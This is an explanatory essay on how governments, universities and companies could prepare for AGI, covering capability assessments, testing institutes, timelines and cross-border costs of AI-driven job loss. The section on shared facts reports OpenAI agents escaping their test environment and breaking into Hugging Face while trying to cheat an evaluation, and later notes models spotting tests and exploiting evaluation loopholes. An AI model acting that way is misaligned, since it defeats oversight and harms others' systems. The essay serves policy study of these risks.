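# How governments, universities and companies could prepare together for AGI and superintelligence

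## What would preparing for AGI involve, and why do it together?

Preparedness for artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the work governments, companies and universities do in advance so that their societies can use very capable AI and withstand the damage it might do. AGI means AI that can do most mental work at least as well as skilled people. Superintelligence means AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Much of the planning concerns frontier models, which are the most capable AI models at a given time, and compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run them. Compute is concentrated in a few places, with the United States having roughly 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity and Europe about 5 per cent, according to the Centre for Future Generations in *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*.

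People in the field do not agree on where AGI begins. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), the full report that the Centre published with the research institute RAND Europe, defines AGI as systems that match or exceed humans at most economically useful cognitive work. Jerome Glenn, who heads the Millennium Project, a futures research network, gives a stricter definition in the Club of Rome's *Urgency of creating governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), under which an AGI could also edit its own code to become more intelligent. In autumn 2026 Greg Brockman of OpenAI welcomed the start of the AGI era, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said that AGI had already arrived. Brockman conceded, according to The Hornet's *Special Edition*, that the term is a "gray, fuzzy thing".

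A ministry that waits for agreement on what "AGI" means may wait a long time. *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) describes a roundtable of about 80 officials, researchers and industry staff at the US Capitol, where speakers proposed watching for particular abilities instead. Their examples were automating a large part of research and development, working without supervision for long periods, and contributing meaningfully to military decisions.

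Preparing for AGI mostly changes what everyone other than its developers can do when it arrives, whereas a pause or ban restrains developers to change when it arrives, or whether it does. Semafor's *View* reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed that the United States and China cooperate on pausing frontier research for a couple of years, with checks against cheating. A recent American executive order is an example of preparation. It creates a voluntary scheme for evaluating frontier models and giving the government early access to them, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.

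Anthropic, which builds the Claude models, has asked for an option to slow or pause AI development that the world could use if it had to. Keeping that option open requires preparation, because nobody can run a pause without ways to measure models and check who is complying. A government can therefore start preparing before it decides whether it supports a pause. Some researchers believe this would fall far short of what is needed. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that companies are not on track to align an AI able to replace their own researchers, which means making it reliably behave as intended. They want developers to pause or slow down substantially. If they are right about alignment, emergency plans and retraining schemes will limit some of the damage but won't address its cause.

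### The main kinds of preparation

Governments need to measure AI capabilities before doing most other preparation, because they cannot plan for abilities they do not know about. A defence ministry learns little about whether a model could plan a cyberattack from its high score on a law school admission test, and speakers at the Washington roundtable thought most existing benchmarks were poorly suited to judging strategic risk. Glenn (2025), in *AGI Governance and the United Nations*, notes that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, announced indicators of progress towards AGI in June 2025. In a July 2026 paper listed on the World Economic Forum's *Global Future Council on Artificial General Intelligence* page, the council's members argue that new abilities may show up in cybersecurity before they show up in benchmark scores.

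An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do and how it behaves. Evaluations for danger check whether a model could help an amateur build a biological weapon, and whether it deceives its supervisors or resists shutdown. It is still undecided who does this testing and what happens afterwards. A draft bill in the US Congress, the Great American AI Act, would give the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year and have it license private auditors. Transformer points out that these auditors would judge whether a developer's precautions are adequate for catastrophic risks, a tougher test than whether the developer follows its own rules.

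Cushioning economic shocks involves supporting people who lose work and funding that support. Many states draw much of their revenue from taxes on wages. If AI takes over paid work, benefit claims rise while revenue from those taxes shrinks, and the gains may go to companies that pay little tax or pay it elsewhere. Negele and colleagues therefore ask how governments could turn growth from AGI into public revenue, as well as how they should retrain displaced workers.

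Schools and public services need time more than anything else. Teachers have to learn what to teach when software can do the homework, and hospitals, courts and regulators have to decide which tasks to hand over and who is responsible for mistakes. They also need technical staff, but companies can usually offer higher pay. Negele and colleagues suggest paying members of an expert AGI team several times normal European Union (EU) salaries.

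Planners prepare for emergencies by writing down who will decide what and rehearsing it. The Federation of American Scientists lists cases worth rehearsing, including misuse by terrorists, an AI system that escapes its operators' control, and a military crisis that AI speeds up. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, ran a full-day exercise with Canada's Privy Council Office in spring 2025, and its *AI National Security Scenarios* urges governments to work through the hardest scenarios at once. A plan also needs a trigger, and Negele and colleagues offer three candidates: models that work alone on month-long tasks, widespread disruption of the labour market, and a credible demonstration of catastrophic misuse.

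Securing access to frontier models matters to nearly every country, because few build their own. A foreign government could block exports of chips, or a foreign company could withdraw its service. Complete self-sufficiency would be enormously expensive, so Negele and colleagues propose sorting uses of AI into tiers. Armed forces, intelligence services and critical infrastructure would probably need AI under European control, while an ordinary office could buy from abroad if the supplier gave credible assurances that service would continue.

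### Three plans compared

The World Economic Forum's council published *Preparing for Artificial General Intelligence* in October 2025. The council's co-chairs are Akiko Murakami, who runs Japan's AI safety institute, and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal. According to the council's summary, the primer covers timelines, emerging risks, AI that carries out AI research, and competition between developers. It also makes recommendations to governments, industry and researchers on transparency, safety and international coordination. The summary doesn't mention schools, tax or access to models, and it doesn't name a body to do the coordinating. In May 2026 the council published a follow-up paper on policy preparedness, which argues that uncertainty about when AGI will arrive has become an excuse for delay. The paper recommends scenario planning and "no-regrets" actions,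 meaning steps that are useful whether AGI comes early or late.

Negele and colleagues find Europe unprepared for AGI in three areas: how well its governments follow frontier AI, how strong its position is in the AI supply chain, and how robust its policies are. They recommend that the President of the European Commission ask a lead author with high political standing and technical credibility to write an "AGI Preparedness Report", ideally within six months, modelled on Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness.

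The researchers give three reasons for responding to an urgent problem by commissioning a report: large mistakes would do serious damage and Europe may have time for only a few attempts; AGI affects economic, social and defence policy; and technical details could change which policy is right. These are fair points, but the researchers also cite a count showing that, a year after Draghi's report, the EU had fully implemented only 43 of its 383 recommendations, about 11 per cent. They reply that the report gave European politicians a common vocabulary and a standard to measure themselves by. That is useful, but it is a modest benefit if AGI is close. The plan's main omission is deliberate. It contains good questions about tax, jobs, emergencies and access, but leaves the answers and their cost to the future report.

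The Millennium Project's work is global and the most specific about institutions. Its *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* describes a study in three phases. First, researchers collected the views of 55 AGI leaders on 22 questions. A group of 335 futurists, diplomats and AGI experts from 65 countries then assessed 40 possible regulations and five models of global governance. Five authors have since written scenarios that run to 2035 and range from failure to success.

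Glenn also chaired an expert panel that reported in May 2025 to the Council of Presidents of the United Nations General Assembly, as The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025) records. The panel wants a special session of the Assembly to discuss four things:

- a global observatory that tracks progress towards AGI and gives early warnings
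- an international system for certifying AGI as secure and trustworthy
- a UN framework convention with shared objectives, including a fair distribution of benefits
- a feasibility study for a UN agency on AGI.

Glenn has added national licensing to these proposals and set a target of three years for completing them all. The panel has distinguished members but little power. The council that convened it consists of former Assembly presidents. The council's 2024 Seoul Declaration, quoted in dw2blog (2025), asked only for a framework and guidelines for the Assembly "to consider". A year after the panel reported, Glenn (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, still listed the special session as something for member states to request. Glenn also relayed Bengio's complaint that the UN's scientific panel on AI had no working group on AGI, and that both academics and industry-affiliated members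 resisted discussing loss of control.

The table sets the three plans against the six kinds of preparation.

| | World Economic Forum primer, in summary | Negele and colleagues | The Millennium Project's UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring capabilities | Transparency | Expert units inside governments | Global observatory |
| Testing for danger | Safety recommendations | Better enforcement of EU rules | Certification |
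| Economic shocks | Nothing listed | Questions on tax and displaced workers | Sharing of benefits under a convention |
| Schools and public services | Nothing listed | Questions on retraining, AI literacy and technical staff | Nothing listed |
| Emergencies | Nothing listed | Questions on triggers and faster decisions | Early warnings |
| Access | Nothing listed | Questions on chips, compute and suppliers | Nothing listed |

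Measurement, testing and coordination attract the most agreement, though some of it comes from the same people. Bengio co-chairs the Forum's council, sat on Glenn's panel and chairs the UN's scientific panel. Schools get the least attention, and even Negele and colleagues address them only through retraining and AI literacy. Neither they nor the UN panel estimate what their proposals would cost or explain how a country with a small budget would take part.

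### What each sector holds

Governments have the authority and tax revenue to compel companies to disclose accidents, pay unemployment benefits to millions of people, change curricula and call out emergency services. But they often lack knowledge of the technology. The Centre for Future Generations observes that European policymakers, with no leading frontier company at home, often rely on outside sources and find technical claims hard to assess. The United States has such companies, but speakers at the Washington roundtable described its government's efforts as fragmented and mostly concerned with today's systems.

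Companies have the models and the compute. OpenAI alone expected to own well over a million AI chips by the end of 2025, according to Negele and colleagues, while the five large computing sites that the EU plans for 2027 and 2028 would hold about 500,000 in total. Companies also know things that outsiders cannot observe, such as what an unreleased model can do and how much of their research AI already does. But they cannot tax or legislate, and a company that reports on the dangers of its own product has an obvious conflict of interest.

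Universities can supply people who understand the models and have no product to sell, and they train future testers, teachers and officials. Few universities could afford frontier-scale compute. Independent experts can also still disagree, as Bengio's complaint about the UN panel shows.

Testing a new model for biological risk needs all three sectors. The developer has to grant access before release, or the test cannot happen. University biologists and computer scientists can design a test that the developer did not write, which makes the result harder to dismiss. A government can add classified knowledge of real weapons programmes, and only a government can order a delay if the result is bad.

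### Why countries would cooperate

Harm from AI crosses borders easily. A criminal group in one country could use a model from another to shut down hospitals in a third, and the third country's AI laws would not have prevented it. The Millennium Project calls such effects global externalities. The Strategic Foresight Group, an Indian think tank, has proposed that countries test frontier models before deployment and report incidents within 72 hours (*Strategic Foresight Group Unveils AI Report*, Free Press Journal, 2026). A quick report would let other hospitals fix the same vulnerability before the attackers reach them.

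Sharing also saves money when a task costs the same however many countries benefit. A careful review of what frontier models can do takes as much work for one government as for thirty. The *International AI Safety Report* is a single assessment for 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD, written by experts they nominated. Some proposals go further and call for countries to build a frontier model jointly, which would cost far more.

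A published risk assessment is a public good, meaning it benefits everyone whether or not they paid for it. A country can therefore free-ride by leaving others to pay, and if enough countries do so, the work may never start. A shared computer is easier to finance because its members can deny access to those who have not contributed.

Countries can also strike better bargains as a group than alone. No developer wants to lose the whole European market, and companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have committed to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which covers risk assessment and cybersecurity. A small member state could hardly have obtained that commitment alone. This advantage depends on the group being able to reach decisions. Hungary once used its veto to delay an €18 billion EU aid package for Ukraine, and Negele and colleagues warn that unanimity rules could obstruct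 spending on compute in the same way.

### How the expected date changes the plan

Current forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ by more than twenty years. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues of the AI Futures Project wrote that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, largely because of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), published in June, gives far later dates. Its median expert gave an 80 per cent chance of AGI before 2100 and, assuming it comes by then, forecast 2050, with a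 one-in-four chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, said 2047. Part of the gap comes from the institute's definition of AGI, which required a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The panel also answered in April and May, before METR's estimate, and its short-range forecasts already looked slow. Its experts expected the best model to manage software tasks of 3.4 hours with 80 per cent success by the end of 2026, but METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, while the survey was still open. The AI Futures Project has more recent evidence, but its forecasts have been unsteady. In December 2025 it put superintelligence at 2034, according to The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology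 humanity ever builds', expert warns*.

Negele and colleagues give a range of 2030 to 2040 or earlier, which falls between the two. The date matters to planners mainly because some preparations take longer than others. If AI overtakes top experts in 2027 or 2028, a new degree course will not yet have produced graduates. Glenn's three-year programme for the UN, which dates from November 2025, would finish at the end of 2028, and the EU's large computing sites would only just be opening. In that case, the preparations worth starting are those that take weeks or months: a reporting line between developers and governments, contracts that guarantee access, an emergency exercise, and a way to pay income support through existing offices. If AGI comes around 2050, slower work such as training teachers, rebuilding the tax system and negotiating a treaty has time to take effect, but chips bought in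 a hurry today would be obsolete long before then.

Nobody can choose between these dates with confidence, which is the case for no-regrets actions, those worth taking whichever date is right. Negele and colleagues add that preparing too late would be worse than preparing too early, because capacity built for an early AGI stays useful if progress slows, whereas a government that planned for 2050 would be badly exposed if AGI arrived in 2028. Trained staff, rehearsed plans and testing laboratories would stay useful because they also help with the AI systems people already use. The largest purchases are less certain to stay useful. Negele and colleagues caution that hundreds of billions of euros spent on data centres and energy could be wasted if frontier technology changes direction.

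## How can countries agree on what AI can do and where it is heading?

Governments often learn what a new AI model can do from the company that built it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents, programs that plan and act on their own towards a goal, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. During OpenAI's testing, the agents escaped their restricted environment to reach the internet while trying to cheat on an evaluation, according to Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*. Most ministries could not have discovered the incident themselves.

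Countries that want to prepare together need a common set of facts early on. If two governments adopted a trigger based on month-long tasks, as Negele and colleagues suggest, they would have to agree on who measures it. Otherwise, one might declare an emergency while the other dismissed the same news as marketing. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share, and that companies largely design the safety tests for their own models. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to check the results. Climate science offers a model for shared assessment, but IAPS's *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* points out that AI's effects are harder to measure and predict, and more complicated by national rivalries.

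### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England asked for a shared scientific assessment, and Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio to lead it. The first full report appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

Governments nominate advisers to the report, but Bengio, as chair, appoints its writers and a group of senior advisers. More than 30 people wrote the second edition, and outside specialists read the early drafts. A fuller draft then went to the governments' nominees, the senior advisers, civil society groups and companies. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list 18 industry reviewers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Developers could comment on an assessment of their own products, but the writers decided which comments to accept.

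A nominee can object to the text on the record but cannot block it. Under the rules for the first report, set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair and secretariat try to bring the nominees to agreement. If they fail, the chair decides, and nominees who still disagree may have their view printed in a footnote or an appendix. The UK government's notice *International AI Safety Report* (2024), updated in July 2025, still describes this option to print dissent for the second edition. These rules prevent one country from holding up publication, but they also mean that no government has formally accepted the findings.

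The second edition lists nominees from 29 countries, including China, India, Kenya and Rwanda, as well as from the EU, the OECD and the UN. It lists none from the United States, although many American researchers and companies contributed. Britain still provides the secretariat, and the UK government (2025) agreed to keep doing so until the participating countries find a long-term international home for the report.

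Bengio and colleagues concluded that AI was improving quickly but unevenly. The best systems answered questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad at gold-medal standard, yet struggled to count the objects in a picture. Coding agents could reliably finish some tasks that would take a human programmer about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. Criminals and groups linked to states were using AI in real cyberattacks. Several developers had added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. The researchers found no effect on total employment, but some signs of weaker demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing.

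More models could tell a test from real use, and more exploited loopholes in evaluations. This finding matters most for anyone trying to establish shared facts, because a model might pass a safety test and still have a dangerous ability that the testers missed.

According to the report, AI progress up to 2030 could slow, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically, for example if AI starts to speed up AI research. Four OECD scenarios illustrate this range, and the Forecasting Research Institute helped develop forecasts of particular abilities. Governments with different expectations can all accept such a range, which is probably why it works in a consensus document. It is less useful to a finance ministry that has to choose one set of assumptions for its budget.

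### The UN's scientific panel

The International AI Safety Report covers risks from frontier AI and gets its advisers from about 30 governments. The UN's panel has a broader subject and audience. UN economists have counted 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, that take no part in the main discussions on governing AI. The panel is meant to give all of them the same evidence at the same time.

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. According to the panel's *FAQ*, an open call drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. The Secretary-General recommended 40 people, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026. They serve for three years, and no more than two may share a nationality. China and the United States have two members each, while Russia, Cabo Verde, and Saint Kitts and Nevis have one each. The last two are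 small states that could hardly produce such an assessment alone. Members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. They elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs.

The panel produces an annual report, which it presents to governments at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and shorter briefs whenever its members think an issue needs one. It may analyse policies but not prescribe them, and the UN doesn't review or approve its findings. The Assembly limited the panel to non-military AI, which excludes AI's part in military decisions, one of the warning signs from the Washington roundtable.

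The panel first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. Its members describe the report as a "broad consensus", meaning that none of them has to endorse every point. The panel serves every UN member, but its secretariat says it could not have done its job without money or in-kind contributions from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private foundation.

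The *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns above all that safeguards cannot keep up with AI's growing capabilities. The panel cites FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, on which the best score rose from 19 per cent in January 2025 to 88 per cent in 2026. It also cites research showing that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. If that continues, the panel expects agents to take on work that takes human programmers days or weeks.

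The members also reported where the evidence conflicts. One American study found a relative fall of roughly 15 per cent in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, while Danish data showed almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. The members took this as a sign that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions, and drew no firm conclusion about the labour market as a whole. This kind of agreement is useful for joint planning because it shows governments that the question is open and that results from one country may not apply in another.

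The two assessments agree on a good deal, but a government should not count the second as separate confirmation of the first, because they are not independent. Bengio leads one and co-leads the other. Two more UN panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the International AI Safety Report. The UN panel also cites that report for some important claims, including that assurances of safety depend largely on developers' goodwill.

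### The network of institutes

Both assessments summarise other people's research, whereas AI safety and security institutes are government bodies that test advanced models themselves and study their risks. Several governments formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. In December 2025 its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US.

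The new name reflects a narrower purpose. Members now focus on how to measure AI well, which they can discuss without agreeing on how strictly to regulate it. But they still have national interests. America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation hosted the December meeting in San Diego, and the standards agency NIST (2026) said the center would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

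Measurement needs attention because two competent institutes can test the same model and get different results. If one lets the model use software tools and try each problem ten times, while the other allows one attempt without tools, the first may report a dangerous ability that the second misses. Results can also differ because one institute gives credit for partly correct answers, or because a software fault stops the model halfway through and the tester records a failure.

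The network's first guidance document, which members completed in July 2026, addresses these problems for third-party evaluators, who work for neither the developer nor the customer. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), sets out the document's four subjects. Testers should first define what they want to find out and choose a suitable benchmark. They should then keep the model's settings and the scoring rules comparable with other tests. They should also improve their methods over several rounds until they get the best performance the model can give, which is known as capability elicitation. Finally, they should keep proper logs and check for common faults.

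Members have left harder questions open and published separate papers on some of them. Singapore's institute asks how to test a whole product, including the tools and data around the model, when most methods test only the model. Canada's institute argues that testers should publish as much about their methods as they can, but withhold details that would help someone build a weapon or break a model's safeguards. Published test questions can also end up in the training data of later models, which then score well from memory.

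Wide membership helps because safeguards don't work equally well everywhere. The UN panel reports that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English. It gives the example of a scam in East Africa that uses mobile money and a local language. A Kenyan tester is more likely to think of such a scam, which a test written in English for American users could easily miss.

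### The Singapore Consensus

China doesn't belong to the network, so researchers from rival countries need other places to work together, and Singapore has provided one. In 2025 it brought together more than 100 experts from 11 countries to agree on which problems in AI safety most need research, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*. The resulting paper, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, builds on the International AI Safety Report, according to its abstract. A second meeting led to a new edition in July 2026, with over 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people from frontier developers, government institutes, universities and civil society.

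*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers research on assessing and building AI systems. Under risk assessment, it lists better evaluations of systems, forecasts of their effects on society, ways to judge the risk of losing control, and secure testing facilities. Under development, it lists research on specifying what a system is for, building it to that specification and verifying that it works as specified. The new edition adds more on making society resilient. It also has a companion report on managing the risks of autonomous agents, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Report* (2026).

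Rivals can agree on such a list partly because endorsing a research question doesn't commit them to a particular answer, to funding the work or to slowing down. Some of the research would also benefit both sides. Secure testing facilities, for example, could let outsiders examine a model without being able to steal it. Two countries that distrusted each other would need something like this before either could check the other's claims. The consensus is good evidence that scientists share a view of the problems, but much weaker evidence of whether their governments would share the results.

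### Slow reports, closed models and too few testers

Assessments that depend on broad agreement take time, and AI changes while they are being written. Bengio and colleagues used evidence published before December 2025, so their half-hour figure for coding tasks was already becoming outdated when the report came out in February. METR's figure in May was just over three hours. The two figures may be based on slightly different definitions of success, but the gap is large.

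The judgement on loss of control also went out of date quickly. In February Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control. By September the UN panel had concluded that the OpenAI incident combined a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it, according to Bengio's announcement of the finding. The two statements are compatible, because by loss of control Bengio and colleagues meant a situation with no clear path to regaining it, and people did stop OpenAI's agents. But a ministry that had read only the February report would have thought the danger more distant.

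Both groups' remedy is to publish shorter documents more often. The International AI Safety Report now has "key updates" between editions, the second of which came out in November 2025 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2025). The UN panel announced its first thematic brief, a study of the OpenAI incident, on 21 September, about two months after OpenAI's disclosure (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026). To move that fast, the panel released an advance version without final editing. This seems sensible for a single event, but a brief on one incident cannot replace a survey of the whole field. The panel's next annual report is due for a UN meeting in May 2027. If Lifland and colleagues are right that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive that year,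 it could be the last full report before such AI arrives.

Access is a more serious weakness, because an institute cannot test a model it cannot reach. Britain's institute, one of the best known, lost access to some new American models in September 2026. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House wanted American officials to review new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before the British institute tested them. Anthropic then stopped British officials from reviewing its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. The White House reversed its request by 11 October, after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, according to a Telegraph account relayed in The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. British testers thus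 needed the cooperation of the American government as well as the developer, and a smaller country would have had less influence with either.

The UN panel proposes independent testing to a common standard, as regulators require for medicines and aircraft. Its members also want trusted evaluators to have deeper access to closed models, because some methods for detecting dishonesty rely on reading a model's internal activity, which a tester cannot do through an ordinary chat window. Disputes over how much outside evaluators may see have made this difficult even where companies cooperate. Lawmakers have so far done more to require accident reporting. The EU will require providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, and President Trump's AI task force said in October that developers must report security incidents. Under such rules, governments would learn of another breach like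 the one at Hugging Face only after it had happened, and testers would not gain access to models before release.

Small states also have few people who could run a test, even if a developer agreed to it. The UN panel suggests building national and regional institutes and lending technical staff to regulators. Those steps would help, but an institute takes years to staff.

France's institute offers advice that a country can use sooner, in a paper for the network on what to prioritise when resources are limited. It recommends that testers start from the decision the test will inform and ask which results would change it. They can then run a small test and investigate further only if they find a warning sign. A health ministry choosing a chatbot for rural clinics, for example, could have a few nurses ask it common questions in the local language and check the answers. It would not need to repeat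 another institute's work on biological weapons if that institute had published its findings. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, make this easier because the ministry doesn't need the developer's permission to test them. But small states will still have to rely on what better-equipped countries can test and are willing to share about the most dangerous capabilities of closed models.

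## How could countries share the cost of economic disruption?

On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, published a four-sentence statement called "We Must Act Now". The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised it (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *We Must Act Now*, launch release, 2026). The signatories warn that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in much less time. They ask economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study what such AI would do to the economy and to build the "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that would make it complement people (MIT Stone Center, *We Must Act Now*, 2026).

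The statement had nearly 2,000 signatories within days, including Paul Krugman on the left and Tyler Cowen on the right, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). Lichtenberg (2026) reported in Fortune that the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed too. Not all the signatories expect mass unemployment. Daron Acemoglu signed, although he had estimated in 2024 that AI would raise productivity by less than 1 per cent over ten years. The statement describes only what AI "may" and "could" do, so economists with very different forecasts can accept it.

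James Görgen, an adviser at Brazil's trade ministry, thinks the four-sentence statement signed by 200 economists commits nobody to anything. In *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*, Görgen (2026) complains that the signatories want guardrails without saying who pays for them, and institutions without saying who controls them. He also objects to the phrase "our economy" because it implies there is only one. A handful of companies from two countries earn most of the revenue, while job losses would be global and would fall hardest on countries that export the services AI agents are learning to perform. The lack of detail is understandable in such a short statement, since 200 economists were unlikely to agree on a tax. The objection to "our economy" is harder to answer, because a country cannot support its displaced workers by taxing companies over which it has no legal claim.

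### How one country loses the jobs and another gains the profits

When a bank replaces call-centre staff in its own country with AI, the government loses tax on their wages but can tax some of the bank's extra profit. If the staff worked abroad, their government loses that tax revenue, and the bank's home country can tax the extra profit. The AI developer may pay tax in a third country.

Tax rules do little to correct this. A government can normally tax a foreign company's profits only if the company has a taxable presence there, such as an office, and a developer can sell AI over the internet without one. *Taxing Cross-Border Services* (2026), a working paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), describes this lack of taxing rights over some digital income as a basic limitation of current rules. Companies can also shift profits by paying their foreign affiliates for services.

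An invented example shows how much a country could lose. Foreign clients pay the country's call centres 1,000 million a year, all of which is assumed to go on wages, and the government taxes those wages at 30 per cent. The clients then replace half of the work with AI, which they buy from a developer in another country for 200 million.

| Yearly amounts in the invented example, in millions | Before | After | Change |
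|---|---|---|---|
| Wages in the exporting country | 1,000 | 500 | −500 |
| Tax on those wages | 300 | 150 | −150 |
| Export income | 1,000 | 500 | −500 |
| Foreign clients' spending | 1,000 | 700 | −300 |
| AI developer's sales | 0 | 200 | +200 |

The government loses 150 million in tax just as more people need help. Paying the displaced workers 40 per cent of their old wages for a year would cost 200 million, more than the sector still pays in tax. The country also has 500 million less in foreign currency to pay for imports such as fuel and medicine. Shops near the call centres also lose customers, a loss not included in the table.

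The outcome could be better if the call-centre companies bought the AI themselves and kept their contracts. Suppose they pay 500 million in wages and 200 million for AI but can still charge 1,000 million. Their profit is 300 million, and a 20 per cent tax on it recovers 60 million. But if clients bargain the price down to 700 million, the profit disappears and the country again keeps 500 million after paying for the AI.

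Foreign governments gain less tax revenue than the exporting country loses. If the clients keep their 300 million saving as profit and pay 20 per cent tax, their governments collect 60 million. If the developer makes 50 million profit on its sales and pays the same rate, its government collects 10 million. Even a treaty that handed over all 70 million would cover less than half of the lost wage tax. The clients also gain much more than the developer, so a scheme that shared only AI companies' profits would leave out most of the gains.

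New jobs make a bigger difference. If every displaced worker found local work at 80 per cent of their old pay, the tax loss would fall from 150 million to 30 million. The lost export income would return only if some of the new work served foreign customers.

Experts at an IMF workshop in December 2025 thought the loss of tax revenue from labour would be most acute in countries that mainly consume AI services rather than produce them (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

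### What has happened to call-centre work so far

The Philippines is a close real-world example. Its outsourcing industry earned about $40 billion from exports in 2025 and accounts for more than 8 per cent of GDP, according to SunStar's *IT-BPM eyes $42B exports, near 2 million jobs in 2026*. The head of an industry association in Cebu estimates that about 90 per cent of the work is still voice and back-office operations, as SunStar's *AI pushes Cebu IT-BPM to reinvent itself* reports.

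Worldwide call-centre employment has fallen 5.3 per cent from its December 2023 peak, according to the workforce data company Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026). Headcount has dropped year on year in only eight of the 70 quarters since 2009, all of them in the past two years. But in the Philippines, the industry's association counted roughly 60,000 more workers in contact centres and business processing in 2025, for a total of 1.68 million, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026).

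Both can be true. The decline began in high-income countries, so some work may have moved to cheaper countries while AI took over some of the rest. The Philippine figure also covers more than call centres. The economist JC Punongbayan notes in The Straits Times that industry totals cannot isolate the effect of AI, because companies can cut some posts while adding others, and might have hired more without AI.

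Revelio compared call-centre employment with other office work in middle-income countries. The two used to move together, but after ChatGPT's launch call-centre employment stalled or fell while other office work kept growing. AI could explain the difference, but so could anything else that affected only call centres.

In July 2026 the Philippine association cut its 2028 target for outsourcing jobs from 2.5 million to a range of 1.85 to 2.14 million. At the bottom of the range, revenue would rise to $43.3 billion while employment fell from 1.89 million to 1.85 million, according to Daily Tribune's *IBPAP unveils 2028 strategy for AI, jobs and higher-value services* (2026). Wage taxes would then grow only if pay rose. Punongbayan thinks the lower target partly corrects an unrealistic one, since reaching 2.5 million would have required jobs to grow by about 9.6 per cent a year, compared with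 3.7 per cent in 2025. American proposals to discourage offshoring could also reduce hiring, regardless of AI's effects.

Headcounts may miss some people who have lost their income. Philippine employers can suspend staff for up to six months without dismissing them, a practice known as "floating status". *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) reports an allegation that one American outsourcing company did this to at least 1,500 call-centre workers.

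In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of the call-centre workers who left for other jobs went into other customer service, sales or office work, usually for lower pay. Only 10.8 per cent moved into better-paid work such as technical support or software.

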